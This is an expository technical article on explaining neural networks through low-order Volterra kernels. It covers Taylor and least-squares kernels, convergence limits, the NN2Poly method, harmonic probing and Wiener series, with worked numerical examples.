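# Explaining neural networks with low-order Volterra kernels: what first-order kernels capture and what they miss

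## Volterra series and what their kernels say about a network

A Volterra series expresses a system's output as a sum of terms of increasing order in its inputs. The zeroth-order term is a constant, the first-order term is a weighted sum of the input values, the second-order term is a weighted sum of products of two input values, and so on. The coefficients of each term form an array called the kernel of that order. Engineers and physiologists have long used such series to describe amplifiers, nerve cells and other systems whose inner workings they could not follow in detail.

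A trained neural network is another such device. It is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, and the network turns one list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say) into another (a score for each digit from 0 to 9). Treating the network as a system means ignoring its layers and studying only how its output depends on its input. If the first one or two kernels account for most of that dependence, a reader can study those few arrays instead of the network. A simpler model used this way in place of a network is called a surrogate.

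The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra introduced the theory in 1887. Norbert Wiener revived it at MIT in the 1940s and 1950s. He rearranged the series into terms that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is white noise, so that experimenters could measure each kernel separately. Wray and Green (1994) linked the series to neural networks in *Calculation of the Volterra kernels of non-linear dynamic systems*. They wanted to find the kernels of biological systems, and showed that a network with one intermediate ("hidden") layer, fed with recent samples of a signal, is equivalent to a Volterra series. They also gave a formula for every kernel in terms of the network's weights, so one could train a network to imitate a nerve cell and then calculate the cell's kernels from the network. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied the network itself in *Toward Understanding Convolutional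 Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective*.

### The series to second order

For a network with d input values x₁, …, x_d and one output y, the series up to second order is

y ≈ h₀ + Σ h₁(i) xᵢ + ΣΣ h₂(i, j) xᵢ xⱼ

where i and j each run from 1 to d. The constant is h₀. The first-order kernel h₁ holds one coefficient per input, and the second-order kernel h₂ holds one for every pair of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Keeping the terms up to some order and dropping the rest is truncation. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same product, the usual convention sets h₂(i, j) equal to h₂(j, i). A network with ten outputs has ten sets of kernels.

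The linear term treats each input separately, so raising x₃ by one unit changes the term's contribution to the output by h₁(3), whatever the other inputs are. The second-order term adds what *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks* (Yun, Krim and Bao, 2026) calls couplings among the inputs. Its entries for two different inputs represent interactions, which are joint effects that differ from the sum of the inputs' separate effects.

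A Volterra series resembles the Taylor series from calculus. To second order, a Taylor series approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus half its second derivative times the distance squared. With several inputs, the slopes give the first-order coefficients and the halved second derivatives give the second-order ones. For a network with a fixed list of inputs, a truncated Volterra series is therefore a polynomial in several variables, and Taylor's formula is one way to choose its coefficients. Volterra extended this approach to systems with memory, where the input is a signal and the output at each moment depends on the signal's values at many moments.

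Consider about the smallest network possible, a single unit with two inputs. It adds them to give u = x₁ + x₂, adds a fixed offset (a bias) of 0.5, and passes the result through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Its output is tanh(u + 0.5). At u = 0 the value is tanh(0.5) = 0.462, the slope is 1 − 0.462² = 0.786, and half the second derivative is −0.462 × 0.786 = −0.363. So, near u = 0,

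tanh(u + 0.5) ≈ 0.462 + 0.786u − 0.363u²

Replacing u with x₁ + x₂ gives a first-order kernel of (0.786, 0.786) and a second-order kernel with four entries, all −0.363. The two mixed entries combine into the term −0.727x₁x₂, whose coefficient is negative because the curve flattens as it rises, so each input has less effect when the other is already high. Without a bias, the expansion of tanh(u) at zero has only odd powers of u and therefore no second-order kernel. Wray and Green pointed out that a bias shifts the curve sideways and makes the even terms appear.

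| Input | True output | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.2 | 0.604 | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| u = 2 | 0.987 | 2.035 | 0.581 |

Close to the expansion point both approximations are good, and the quadratic is nearly exact. At u = 2 both are bad. The linear value is more than twice the largest output the unit can produce. The quadratic value has a smaller error, but the parabola peaks at about u = 1.08 and then falls, whereas the unit's output never falls as u rises. The quadratic surrogate therefore gives the wrong direction for the effect of increasing u at u = 2.

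### Weight vectors and filters

In a fully connected network, each input has its own independent weight into every first-layer unit, so the first-order kernel is a vector of d weights, one per input. If the input is an image, one can display the vector as a picture of the same size, bright where a brighter pixel raises the output and dark where it lowers the output.

A convolutional network applies the same small array of weights, a filter, at every position of its input. Shifting the input therefore shifts the output by the same amount, at least away from the edges. For a one-dimensional signal x(t) the series becomes

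y(t) ≈ h₀ + Σ h₁(τ) x(t − τ) + ΣΣ h₂(τ, σ) x(t − τ) x(t − σ)

where the sums run over the offsets τ and σ. The coefficients now depend on how far an input value lies from the output position, and no longer on where in the signal it lies. The linear term is itself a convolution, with h₁ as its filter. This follows from the symmetry: as Mohseni, Duffield and Wong (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*, note, any continuous linear operation that respects shifts is a convolution. However many layers such a network has, its first-order kernel is one filter, the same everywhere. If the tanh unit slides along a signal, so that y(t) = tanh(x(t) + x(t − 1) + 0.5), its first-order kernel is the two-entry filter (0.786, 0.786) at every t.

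Many image classifiers end with fully connected layers, which break the shift symmetry, so the first-order kernel from image to final score is again a weight vector even though the convolutional part has a filter. Li and colleagues observe that a filter as long as the signal, applied at a single position, is a weight vector in reverse order. A Taylor expansion yields one filter only if shifts leave the expansion point unchanged, as they do for a uniformly grey image. Around a photograph, the slopes generally differ from place to place.

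### Boyd and Chua's theorem

Few networks are exactly polynomials, so a finite Volterra series can usually only approximate them. *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* (Boyd and Chua, 1985) proves the standard result, that a finite series can come close to any system that meets two conditions. The first is time invariance, which means that delaying the input delays the output equally and changes nothing else. The second is fading memory, which means roughly that two inputs that have nearly agreed in the recent past must give nearly the same output now, however much they differed long ago. More exactly, there must be weights w(0), w(1), w(2), … that decline to zero, such that the present outputs for inputs u and v are as close as desired whenever the largest value of w(k)·|u(−k) − v(−k)| over all k ≥ 0 is small enough.

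Under these conditions, for any bound on the input values and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a finite Volterra series whose output stays within ε of the system's output at every time step, for every discrete-time input within the bound. In continuous time, the theorem also requires a limit on how fast the input changes. Bounding the worst-case error in this way is a stronger guarantee than a small average error.

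Boyd and Chua's example of a peak-hold device shows why fading memory is needed. The device outputs the highest input value so far, so a single pulse of height 1 moves its output from 0 to 1 permanently. The output of any finite Volterra series is h₀ before the pulse and returns to h₀ long after it. Because the same constant h₀ has to approximate both 0 and 1, the error is at least one half either before the pulse or long after it.

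Convolutional networks meet the conditions fairly well because their filters are the same everywhere and each output depends only on a bounded stretch of input. Li and colleagues rely on the theorem when they truncate the series for such networks. For a fully connected network with a fixed number of inputs, the older Weierstrass theorem is enough, since it guarantees that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region arbitrarily closely.

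The theorem also covers systems that have no exact Volterra series. One of Boyd and Chua's examples is a saturator, which is linear up to a threshold and constant beyond it. A Volterra series that is linear for small inputs is linear for all inputs, so no Volterra series can reproduce the corner at the threshold. Another of their systems maps a constant input a to |a|, which has a corner at zero. The ReLU, a common unit in modern networks that passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, has the same kind of corner.

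The theorem does not limit the order an approximation may need. Between −1 and 1, the best straight-line approximation to |a| is the constant 0.5, with a worst error of 0.5. The best quadratic is a² + 0.125, with a worst error of 0.125. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes a polynomial of degree about 28. Boyd and Chua called it "a harder question" whether a reasonably small approximating system would be enough, and they knew of no general procedure for finding one from measurements.

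The same point is clearer for the tanh unit. Some polynomial lies within 0.01 of tanh(u + 0.5) for every u between −2 and 2, but adding terms to the Taylor series around u = 0 does not lead to it. The cubic term is −0.094u³, and including it changes the approximation at u = 2 from 0.581 to −0.172, further from the true value of 0.987. Later terms do not fix this, because the series converges only when u is within about 1.65 of zero. So an accurate finite series can exist even when the first two or three terms of a particular series approximate the function poorly.

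The choice of coefficients matters as much as their number. A Taylor kernel comes from the network's derivatives at one chosen input, called the expansion point, and for small networks one can calculate it from the weights. A least-squares kernel minimises the mean squared error against the network over a stated distribution of inputs, and one can fit it using only the network's inputs and outputs.

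### How many coefficients

Higher-order kernels have many more coefficients. Each image in MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 input values, so the first-order kernel for one output has 784 coefficients. The second-order kernel needs only one coefficient for each product xᵢxⱼ with i no greater than j, which gives 784 × 785 / 2 = 307,720. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) counts them this way. The third-order kernel has 80,622,640. In general, the number of coefficients of order r grows roughly as the r-th power of the number of inputs.

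These figures are for one output. A digit classifier has ten outputs, so its second-order kernels hold about 3.1 million coefficients. A fully connected classifier with one hidden layer of 100 units has fewer than 80,000 weights, so the second-order kernels meant to summarize it are nearly forty times its size. Shared filters greatly reduce these numbers. A kernel that covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 first-order and 325 second-order coefficients. But the patch that influences one output widens with every layer, so the number of coefficients rises too. In practice, "low-order" nearly always means first or second order.

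### Faithfulness and readability

The faithfulness of a surrogate is how closely it matches the network's outputs, or the network's responses when someone changes the inputs. Comparing outputs is the common test, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations. For numerical outputs a convenient measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If f(x) is the network's output and g(x) the surrogate's,

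FVU = mean of (f(x) − g(x))² ÷ variance of f(x), and R² = 1 − FVU

with both averages taken over the same distribution of inputs. An R² of 1 means a perfect match. An R² of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant equal to the network's average output. For a least-squares surrogate with a constant term, R² is the share of the network's variance that the surrogate reproduces. A Taylor surrogate carries no such guarantee, and its R² can be negative.

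A surrogate's R² depends on the inputs used to compute it. If u takes the values −0.2, 0 and 0.2 equally often, the linear Taylor surrogate for the tanh unit has an R² of 0.99. If the values are −2, 0 and 2, its R² drops to 0.40, and that of the quadratic surrogate is −0.53, which is worse than always predicting the mean output. The quadratic surrogate is more accurate than the linear one at u = 2, but at u = −2 it gives −2.565, while the true output is −0.905.

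Matching a network's outputs on typical inputs is also a weaker test than predicting what happens after an input changes. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, a surrogate with weights (1.573, 0) has the same R² as one with weights (0.786, 0.786), but it wrongly implies that changing x₂ alone does nothing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, bases its definition on the stricter test, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Faithfulness comes in degrees under either test, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for grading it rather than treating it as all or nothing.

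A surrogate can be faithful to a network without predicting the data well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) used the R² of a linear surrogate against a network as a "linearity score" on several regression tasks. Some surrogates matched their network closely but missed its predictive gains over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the data less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. This is not a defect in a surrogate meant to explain the network, but it means that a high R² against the network is not evidence about the task.

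Readability is separate from faithfulness, and the two often conflict. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice of a surrogate as a trade-off between a faithfulness term and a simplicity term, such as the number of non-zero coefficients. A first-order kernel for a digit classifier can be shown as a 28-by-28 picture, which is as easy to look at when the kernel's R² is 0.2 as when it is 0.95. A second-order kernel may match the network far better, but nobody can take in its 307,720 numbers without a way to condense them.

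## Computing kernels from a network's weights

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through an activation function, such as tanh. The sums are linear, so every term above first order comes from the activation functions. To compute Taylor kernels from the weights, one replaces each activation function with the first few terms of its Taylor series, expands the result, and collects the terms of each order in the original inputs. Wray and Green did this for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) also lists a 1997 paper in which Marmarelis and Zhao related networks of this type to Volterra models. Li and colleagues extended the approach to deep convolutional networks.

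### One hidden layer

The simplest case has a convolution with a filter h, an activation function σ, and a second convolution with a filter g. Writing * for convolution, the output is

y = g * σ(h * x)

Let u = h * x be the signal that enters the activation function. Its Taylor series at zero is

σ(u) = σ(0) + σ′(0)u + ½σ″(0)u² + …

Convolution with g is linear, so it acts on each term separately. The constant term becomes σ(0) times the sum of g's entries. The linear term becomes σ′(0) · g * (h * x). Two convolutions in a row equal a single convolution with a longer filter, which Li and colleagues write as g ⊛ h. Its entries are

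(g ⊛ h)(t) = Σ g(k) h(t − k), with the sum over k

The first-order kernel is therefore σ′(0)(g ⊛ h). The squared term produces products of two input values, and its kernel is

½σ″(0) Σ g(k) h(τ − k) h(ρ − k)

for the pair of offsets τ and ρ. If the hidden layer has several filters, each one contributes kernels of this form and the contributions add up.

Li and colleagues mostly use the sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. At zero its value is ½, its slope is ¼ and its second derivative is 0. If h = (1, 2) and g = (1, −1), then g ⊛ h = (1, 1, −2), and the first-order kernel is (0.25, 0.25, −0.5). The second-order kernel is zero, as it is for a tanh unit without a bias. If the hidden units have a bias b, the same derivation works with the series expanded around b, so σ′(b) and σ″(b) replace σ′(0) and σ″(0).

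Other common components fit the same scheme. Average pooling, which replaces a small region with its mean, is a convolution whose filter entries are all equal. A residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, adds 1 to the first-order kernel's entry at offset zero. The combined filter grows quickly when layers move their filters several positions at a time. For example, three layers with filters of length 3, each moving two positions at a time, combine into a filter of length 15 that moves eight positions at a time.

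### Several layers

A deeper network feeds one truncated series into another. The algebra is easiest to follow with filters of length one, so that each kernel is a single number. Let the lower part of the network compute y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² and the upper part z = b₀ + b₁y + b₂y². Substituting the first expression into the second gives

| Order in x | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | b₀ + b₁a₀ + b₂a₀² |
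| 1 | b₁a₁ + 2b₂a₀a₁ |
| 2 | b₁a₂ + b₂a₁² + 2b₂a₀a₂ |
| 3 | 2b₂a₁a₂ |
| 4 | b₂a₂² |

For longer filters, Li and colleagues replace these products with operations like ⊛. When they tested the rules on random kernels, the stacked and combined versions differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

Stacking parts of order n and m gives a series of order up to nm, so two second-order series combine into a fourth-order one. Similarly, *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (2025) proves that a network with L layers and polynomial activation functions of degree d is itself a polynomial of degree at most d^L. With three layers, each approximated to fifth order, the order can reach 125.

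The first-order coefficient in the table contains a₀, the lower part's constant. So one cannot find a deep network's first-order kernel by combining only the first-order kernels of its parts. Li and colleagues work this out for three convolutions with two sigmoids between them, f * σ(g * σ(h * x)). When the input is zero, the inner sigmoid outputs ½ everywhere, and the outer sigmoid receives c, which is half the sum of g's entries. Using the sigmoid's series up to fifth order, they obtain the first-order kernel

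¼ · (¼ − (3/48)c² + (5/480)c⁴) · (f ⊛ g ⊛ h)

The filters determine the kernel's shape, and the constant c changes only its scale. The expression in brackets approximates the outer sigmoid's slope at c. At c = 1 it gives 0.198, and the true slope is 0.197. At c = 2 it gives 0.167 instead of 0.105, and at c = 3 it gives 0.531 instead of 0.045, although a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Truncating the series therefore introduces errors into the low-order kernels as well as removing the high-order ones.

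The first-order kernel can be computed without this error, because the chain rule gives the slope σ′(c) directly, and the software that trains networks computes such derivatives automatically. Series methods are more useful for the higher orders, where the number of derivatives grows quickly.

### Li and colleagues' check of the formula

To check the one-layer formula, Li and colleagues compared the output of the sigmoid network with the series up to fifth order, using a random signal of 64 values and random filters of 9 and 5 values. The square root of the summed squared errors was 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

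Li and colleagues had scaled the signal and both filters to unit norm, so the squares of each one's entries summed to 1. A typical value in such a signal is about 0.125, and values after the first convolution are about the same size and cannot exceed 1. At u = 0.125, the straight line ½ + u/4 is within 0.00005 of the sigmoid, so the test hardly involved the sigmoid's curvature. They chose this scale deliberately because the expansion is accurate only near zero. The result confirms their algebra, but it is little evidence about trained networks, whose weights and inputs can produce much larger sums. For networks with many layers, they recommend fitting the kernels to inputs and outputs, as they did for a classifier of handwritten digits.

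### NN2Poly

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, developed a similar method for fully connected networks with any number of layers. Their algorithm finds a polynomial in the original inputs for every unit, one layer at a time:

1. In the first hidden layer, the weighted sum that enters each unit is already a polynomial of order one, with the bias as its constant.
2. The algorithm substitutes this polynomial into the Taylor series of the activation function around zero, multiplies out the powers, and collects the terms. This gives a polynomial for the unit's output.
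3. Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of those outputs, which is again a polynomial. The algorithm repeats step 2 for that layer and continues up to the network's output.

A classifier has one polynomial per class. It describes the class's score before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

Most of the work is in step 2. When the algorithm squares a polynomial, for example, the new coefficient of x₂x₃ combines two products, the old constant times the old coefficient of x₂x₃ and the old coefficient of x₂ times that of x₃. Coefficients of larger terms can combine many more products. For example, there are eleven ways to split x₁²x₂x₃ into factors. The splits depend only on the pattern of repeated variables, so the algorithm computes them once for each pattern and reuses them.

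With third-order series and four hidden layers, the final polynomial would have order 3⁴ = 81. Morala and colleagues therefore set a maximum order, usually 2 or 3, and drop all higher-order terms at every layer. This does not change the remaining coefficients, because multiplying polynomials never lowers the order of a term. But it assumes the discarded terms contribute little to the output.

The order of the Taylor series is a separate choice, and it affects the low-order coefficients. For the unit tanh(u + 0.5), the exact second-order coefficient at u = 0 is −0.363. NN2Poly expands tanh around zero, where the series has no squared term, so the u² coefficient has to come from higher powers of (u + 0.5). The cubic term alone gives −0.5. Adding the fifth-order term changes this to −0.333, and adding the seventh-order term changes it to −0.369. Expanding around the bias, as in Wray and Green's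 formula, gives the exact value directly.

The series is accurate only if the sums entering the units stay small. Morala and colleagues ensure this by scaling every input to lie between −1 and 1 and training the network so that the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights, including its bias, add up to 1. The sum entering each first-layer unit then also lies between −1 and 1. Since tanh maps that interval into itself, the same holds for every later layer. *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) describes software that applies a slightly looser constraint. After each training batch, it shrinks the weights of any hidden unit whose absolute values add up to more than 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

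### Tests of NN2Poly

To show what the constraint does, Morala and colleagues generated 500 data points from the formula 4X₁ − 3X₂X₃ plus a little noise. They trained two networks on the data, each with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units, and constrained the weights of only one. They then computed polynomials up to third order. In their scatter plots, the polynomial matched the constrained network closely and the unconstrained one poorly. The match was poor because many of the sums entering the unconstrained network's units fell where the Taylor series is inaccurate. The range of these sums widened in its deeper layers, whereas it narrowed in those of the constrained network.

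They repeated the constrained case with ten networks and averaged the coefficients. The two largest belonged to X₂X₃ and X₁, the two terms in the formula. The X₂X₃ coefficient depends on the biases because the Taylor series of tanh at zero has no second-degree term. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) found a related effect during training. On a task that requires combining two elements, tanh networks learned differently from networks with polynomial activation functions, which is consistent with tanh's missing second-degree term.

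In a larger simulation using second-order formulas in five variables, Morala and colleagues trained constrained networks with 1, 3, 5 and 7 hidden layers, 50 or 100 units per layer, and tanh, sigmoid or softplus (ln(1 + e^u)) activations. They used Taylor series up to order 8, kept polynomial terms up to order 3, and repeated each setting 20 times. The polynomials' errors against the networks were low overall. They rose somewhat with depth for tanh, but were lower and fell with depth for the sigmoid and softplus. However, only the tanh networks learned the data satisfactorily. The small errors for the other two are weak evidence because a network that has learned little may have a simple output that is easy to match.

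The two real datasets were tables of numerical variables. The Boston Housing data cover 506 areas, and the target is the median home value. Morala and colleagues trained ten constrained tanh networks, the same size as before, on 404 of the areas. Third-order polynomials closely matched the networks' predictions. The largest average coefficients were for the share of lower-status residents (negative), the number of rooms (positive), the crime rate (negative) and the distance to employment centres (negative).

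The Covertype data are much larger, with 581,012 patches of forest, 54 variables and seven forest types. The network predicted the correct type for 71.7% of the test patches. The table compares its predictions with those of the polynomials.

| Highest order kept | Coefficients per forest type | Same predicted type as the network | Mean squared error, type 1 | Mean squared error, type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
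| 1 | 55 | 99.342% | 0.0045 | 0.0430 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.339% | 0.0044 | 0.0406 |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.311% | 0.0501 | 0.4186 |

The percentages measure how often the surrogate agrees with the network, not how often the predicted type is correct. A linear surrogate chooses the same type as this network more than 99% of the time, so the network's rule for choosing a type is close to linear. Adding second-order terms barely changes the errors, but adding third-order terms makes them about ten times larger. Morala and colleagues' explanation is that a higher-order Taylor approximation can be accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. For tanh, the cubic approximation is less accurate than the linear one once the input exceeds about 1.6.

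The first-order coefficients also revealed a weakness of the network, which had not learned to recognise aspen. Aspen grows on high plains and mountains, but its polynomial had a negative coefficient for elevation. The network predicted aspen for none of the test patches, although 1,960 of them were aspen.

These tests show that the conversion works when the network's weights are constrained to suit it. Most existing networks have no such constraint, and imposing it can slow training. In an example from the software paper, Morala and colleagues trained a constrained network for 900 passes through the data, and its error barely fell during the first 200. The constraint also keeps the inputs to tanh in the range where the function is nearly linear. For example, tanh(0.3) is 0.291. Constrained networks are therefore likely to be easier to approximate at low order than ordinary ones.

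### Networks with feedback

Engineers often predict a machine's motion with a network that takes recent forces and the machine's recent positions as inputs. The output depends on earlier outputs, so one cannot read the kernels directly off the expanded formula. *MIMO Volterra kernel recovery in the frequency domain using neural networks* (Preston, Rogers and Worden, 2026) solves this with harmonic probing, an older technique that it extends to networks with several inputs and outputs.

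The idea is to feed in a pure tone, e^(iΩt), where Ω is the frequency. To first order the output is the same tone multiplied by a number H₁(Ω), which describes how strongly the system amplifies the tone and how much it delays it. The function H₁ is the Fourier transform of the first-order kernel, and so contains the same information. For one input x, one output y and tanh units with biases bⱼ, the network is

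y(t) = Σⱼ wⱼ tanh(bⱼ + Σₘ uⱼₘ x(t − mδ) + Σₖ vⱼₖ y(t − kδ))

where δ is the time step. Leaving aside the constant, one replaces each tanh with its slope at bⱼ. The total weight on the input m steps ago is then pₘ = Σⱼ wⱼ tanh′(bⱼ) uⱼₘ, and the total weight on the output k steps ago is qₖ = Σⱼ wⱼ tanh′(bⱼ) vⱼₖ. Substituting the tone for x and H₁(Ω) times the tone for y, and solving, gives

H₁(Ω) = Σₘ pₘ e^(−iΩmδ) ÷ (1 − Σₖ qₖ e^(−iΩkδ))

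Feeding in two tones, with frequencies Ω₁ and Ω₂, gives the second-order kernel. The output contains a new tone at Ω₁ + Ω₂ whose amplitude is 2H₂(Ω₁, Ω₂). Three tones give the third-order kernel in the same way.

Preston and colleagues tested this on simulated masses joined by dampers and by linear and nonlinear springs. Because they knew the equations of motion, they could calculate the true kernels. With two masses and a network of 32 hidden units, the first- and second-order kernels closely matched the true ones. The third-order kernel had the right overall shape but visible errors, partly because its calculation uses the lower-order kernels, including their errors.

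The network itself predicted the simulated motion well, leaving 0.02% of the variance unexplained for two masses and 0.10% for five. With 5% noise in the training data, these figures rose to 1.3% and 4.9%, and the recovered kernels became less accurate, especially at high frequencies. Preston and colleagues stopped the tanh series at third order. That was the highest order of nonlinearity in the springs, and they expected further terms to cause convergence problems.

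### Where the series converges

Those problems arise because a Taylor series works only within a certain distance of its expansion point, called the radius of convergence. *Logistic counterexamples* gives the general rule that this radius is the distance to the nearest point, real or complex, where the function breaks down. The tanh function is smooth for all real inputs, but Wolfram Research's *Tanh* lists an expansion at the imaginary number iπ/2, where the function becomes infinite. Its series at zero therefore converges only for inputs of size below π/2, or about 1.57. The sigmoid is a stretched and shifted tanh, and *activation fns* gives the relation as σ(u) = (tanh(u/2) + 1)/2. Halving the input doubles the radius, so the sigmoid's series at zero converges only for inputs of size below π, or about 3.14.

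The table shows the sigmoid's series at four inputs.

| Input u | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 7 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 1.250 | 0.688 | 1.194 | 0.733 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 1.500 | 0.167 | 2.300 | −1.154 | 0.982 |

At u = 1, a few terms give an accurate value. At u = 3, the series converges, but so slowly that the seventh-order value is still off by 0.22. At u = 4, each added term increases the error.

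Expanding around the bias moves the region of convergence to where the unit operates and also enlarges it. For a tanh unit with bias b, the radius is √(b² + π²/4). A unit with a bias of 2 lies outside the region of convergence around zero even when all its inputs are zero, but the series around its bias converges for changes smaller than about 2.5. Ordinary training does not keep the sum entering each hidden unit within that unit's region. If the sum leaves the region at one unit for some input, the error passes into every later layer, where further powers can magnify it.

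### ReLU, max pooling and normalisation

ReLU has no Taylor series at zero, because its slope jumps there from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues replace it with a smooth function,

s(x) = (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx))

which approaches ReLU as α grows. Its slope is the sigmoid of αx, which equals ½ at zero. Differentiating again gives α times the sigmoid's slope at αx, so the second derivative at zero is α/4. The series begins

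s(x) = (ln 2)/α + x/2 + (α/8)x² − (α³/192)x⁴ + …

The logarithm is singular where 1 + e^(αx) = 0. The nearest such points are x = ±iπ/α, so the radius of convergence is π/α.

| α | Largest difference from ReLU | Second derivative at zero | Radius of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.314 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 25 | 0.031 |

As the smooth function approaches ReLU, the second-order coefficient of its Taylor series grows to infinity and the radius of convergence shrinks to zero. The first-order coefficient converges to ½, the average of ReLU's two slopes. A first-order kernel computed this way therefore represents every ReLU as a linear unit that halves its input, whereas a real ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. The *nn2poly* software does not accept ReLU networks.

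Biases remove the infinity but do not make the series much more useful. If a ReLU unit's summed input has a nonzero value b at the expansion point, the unit is exactly linear until that sum reaches the corner, a distance |b| away. At the expansion point, its slope is 0 or 1 and all its higher derivatives are zero, so the resulting kernels do not represent the corner.

The failure comes from using derivatives at one point, since polynomials can approximate both ReLU and |a| well over an interval. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) derives polynomial approximations for whole networks whose activation functions are Lipschitz, meaning that their steepness stays below a fixed bound. ReLU meets this condition.

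Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image, causes a similar difficulty. For a given image, it acts as a linear filter with a 1 at the position of the largest value and 0 elsewhere. The filter may change for another image because the largest value may be in a different position. For two values, max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, so the function has a corner wherever a and b are equal.

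Normalisation layers rescale a signal from x to ax + b. If a and b are fixed, as they normally are for batch normalisation after training, this is a linear step that merges into the neighbouring filters. Layer normalisation instead calculates a and b from the current input. Li and colleagues note that the kernels then vary with the input, as with max pooling, and leave such networks to future work.

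## Fitting kernels to a network's inputs and outputs

One can also obtain kernels from a network's inputs and outputs alone, by choosing a distribution of inputs, recording the network's output for many samples from it, and finding the kernels that reproduce those outputs with the least error. The inputs can be real data, random noise or small variations on a single example. Fitting uses no derivatives, so it also works on ReLU networks.

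### Least squares

A first-order surrogate has a constant α and a weight vector β, and the aim is to minimise the mean of (f(x) − α − β·x)² over the chosen distribution. Writing E for that mean, setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = E[f(x)] − β·E[x]. Setting the derivatives with respect to the weights to zero makes the remaining error uncorrelated with every input, which gives

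β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)]

Here Cov[x] is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Cov[x, f(x)] lists the covariance of each input with the output. This is ordinary linear regression, fitted to the network's outputs instead of measured data.

For the unit tanh(u + 0.5), if u takes the values −0.2, 0 and 0.2 equally often, the least-squares slope is 0.783, close to the Taylor slope of 0.786. If the values are −2, 0 and 2 instead, the least-squares slope is 0.473. On these wider inputs, the least-squares line has an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.40 for the Taylor line.

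The inverse covariance matrix corrects for correlations between inputs. Suppose f(x) = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their covariances with the output are 1 and 0.8, although x₂ has no effect on the output. Multiplying these covariances by the inverse matrix gives the correct weights, (1, 0).

The correction can fail when the function is nonlinear. Let x₁ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let x₂ = x₁² − 1, and let f(x) = x₁². On these inputs f(x) equals 1 + x₂, so least squares gives x₂ a weight of 1 and x₁ a weight of 0, even though f depends only on x₁. A least-squares kernel fitted to real images can also highlight pixels that have no effect on the network but are statistically related to pixels that do. If a pixel never varies, as in the corners of MNIST images, Cov[x] has no inverse and the pixel's weight is arbitrary.

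The same regression gives higher-order kernels if one adds the products xᵢxⱼ, xᵢxⱼxₖ and so on as extra inputs. With M coefficients it requires solving a system with an M-by-M matrix. Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, avoid listing the products. Expanding (1 + x·x′)^p produces every product up to order p, so one can write the surrogate as a weighted sum over the N recorded inputs x₁, …, x_N:

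g(x) = Σ aₙ (1 + x·xₙ)^p

Finding the N weights aₙ requires an N-by-N matrix, whatever the order. The linear part of each term is p(x·xₙ), so the first-order kernel is p Σ aₙxₙ. When N is smaller than M, many polynomials fit the recorded outputs equally well, and the kernels depend partly on which of them the method selects.

### Wiener's series and white noise

Adding higher-order terms to a regression can change the coefficients of the lower-order ones. The review *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* notes that the linear kernel in the best second-order model generally differs from the best linear fit. For f(x) = x², with x Gaussian around a mean of 1, the best straight line has a slope of 2, but the best quadratic is x² itself, whose first-order coefficient is 0.

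Wiener's version of the series removes this dependence for white noise, in which every input value comes independently from the same Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Its first three terms are

G₀ = k₀

G₁ = Σ k₁(i) xᵢ

G₂ = ΣΣ k₂(i, j) xᵢxⱼ − σ² Σ k₂(i, i)

The constant subtracted in G₂ makes its average zero, so it is uncorrelated with G₀. The third-order term includes a linear correction that makes it uncorrelated with G₁. Adding a term therefore leaves the earlier ones unchanged, and stopping at any order gives the least-squares polynomial of that order.

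Lee and Schetzen showed in 1965 how to measure these kernels by correlating the output with the noise:

k₁(i) = E[(y − k₀) xᵢ] ÷ σ²

k₂(i, j) = E[(y − G₀ − G₁) xᵢxⱼ] ÷ 2σ⁴

The first formula is the least-squares solution for white noise, where Cov[x] has σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It requires no matrix inversion, which made the method popular in physiology.

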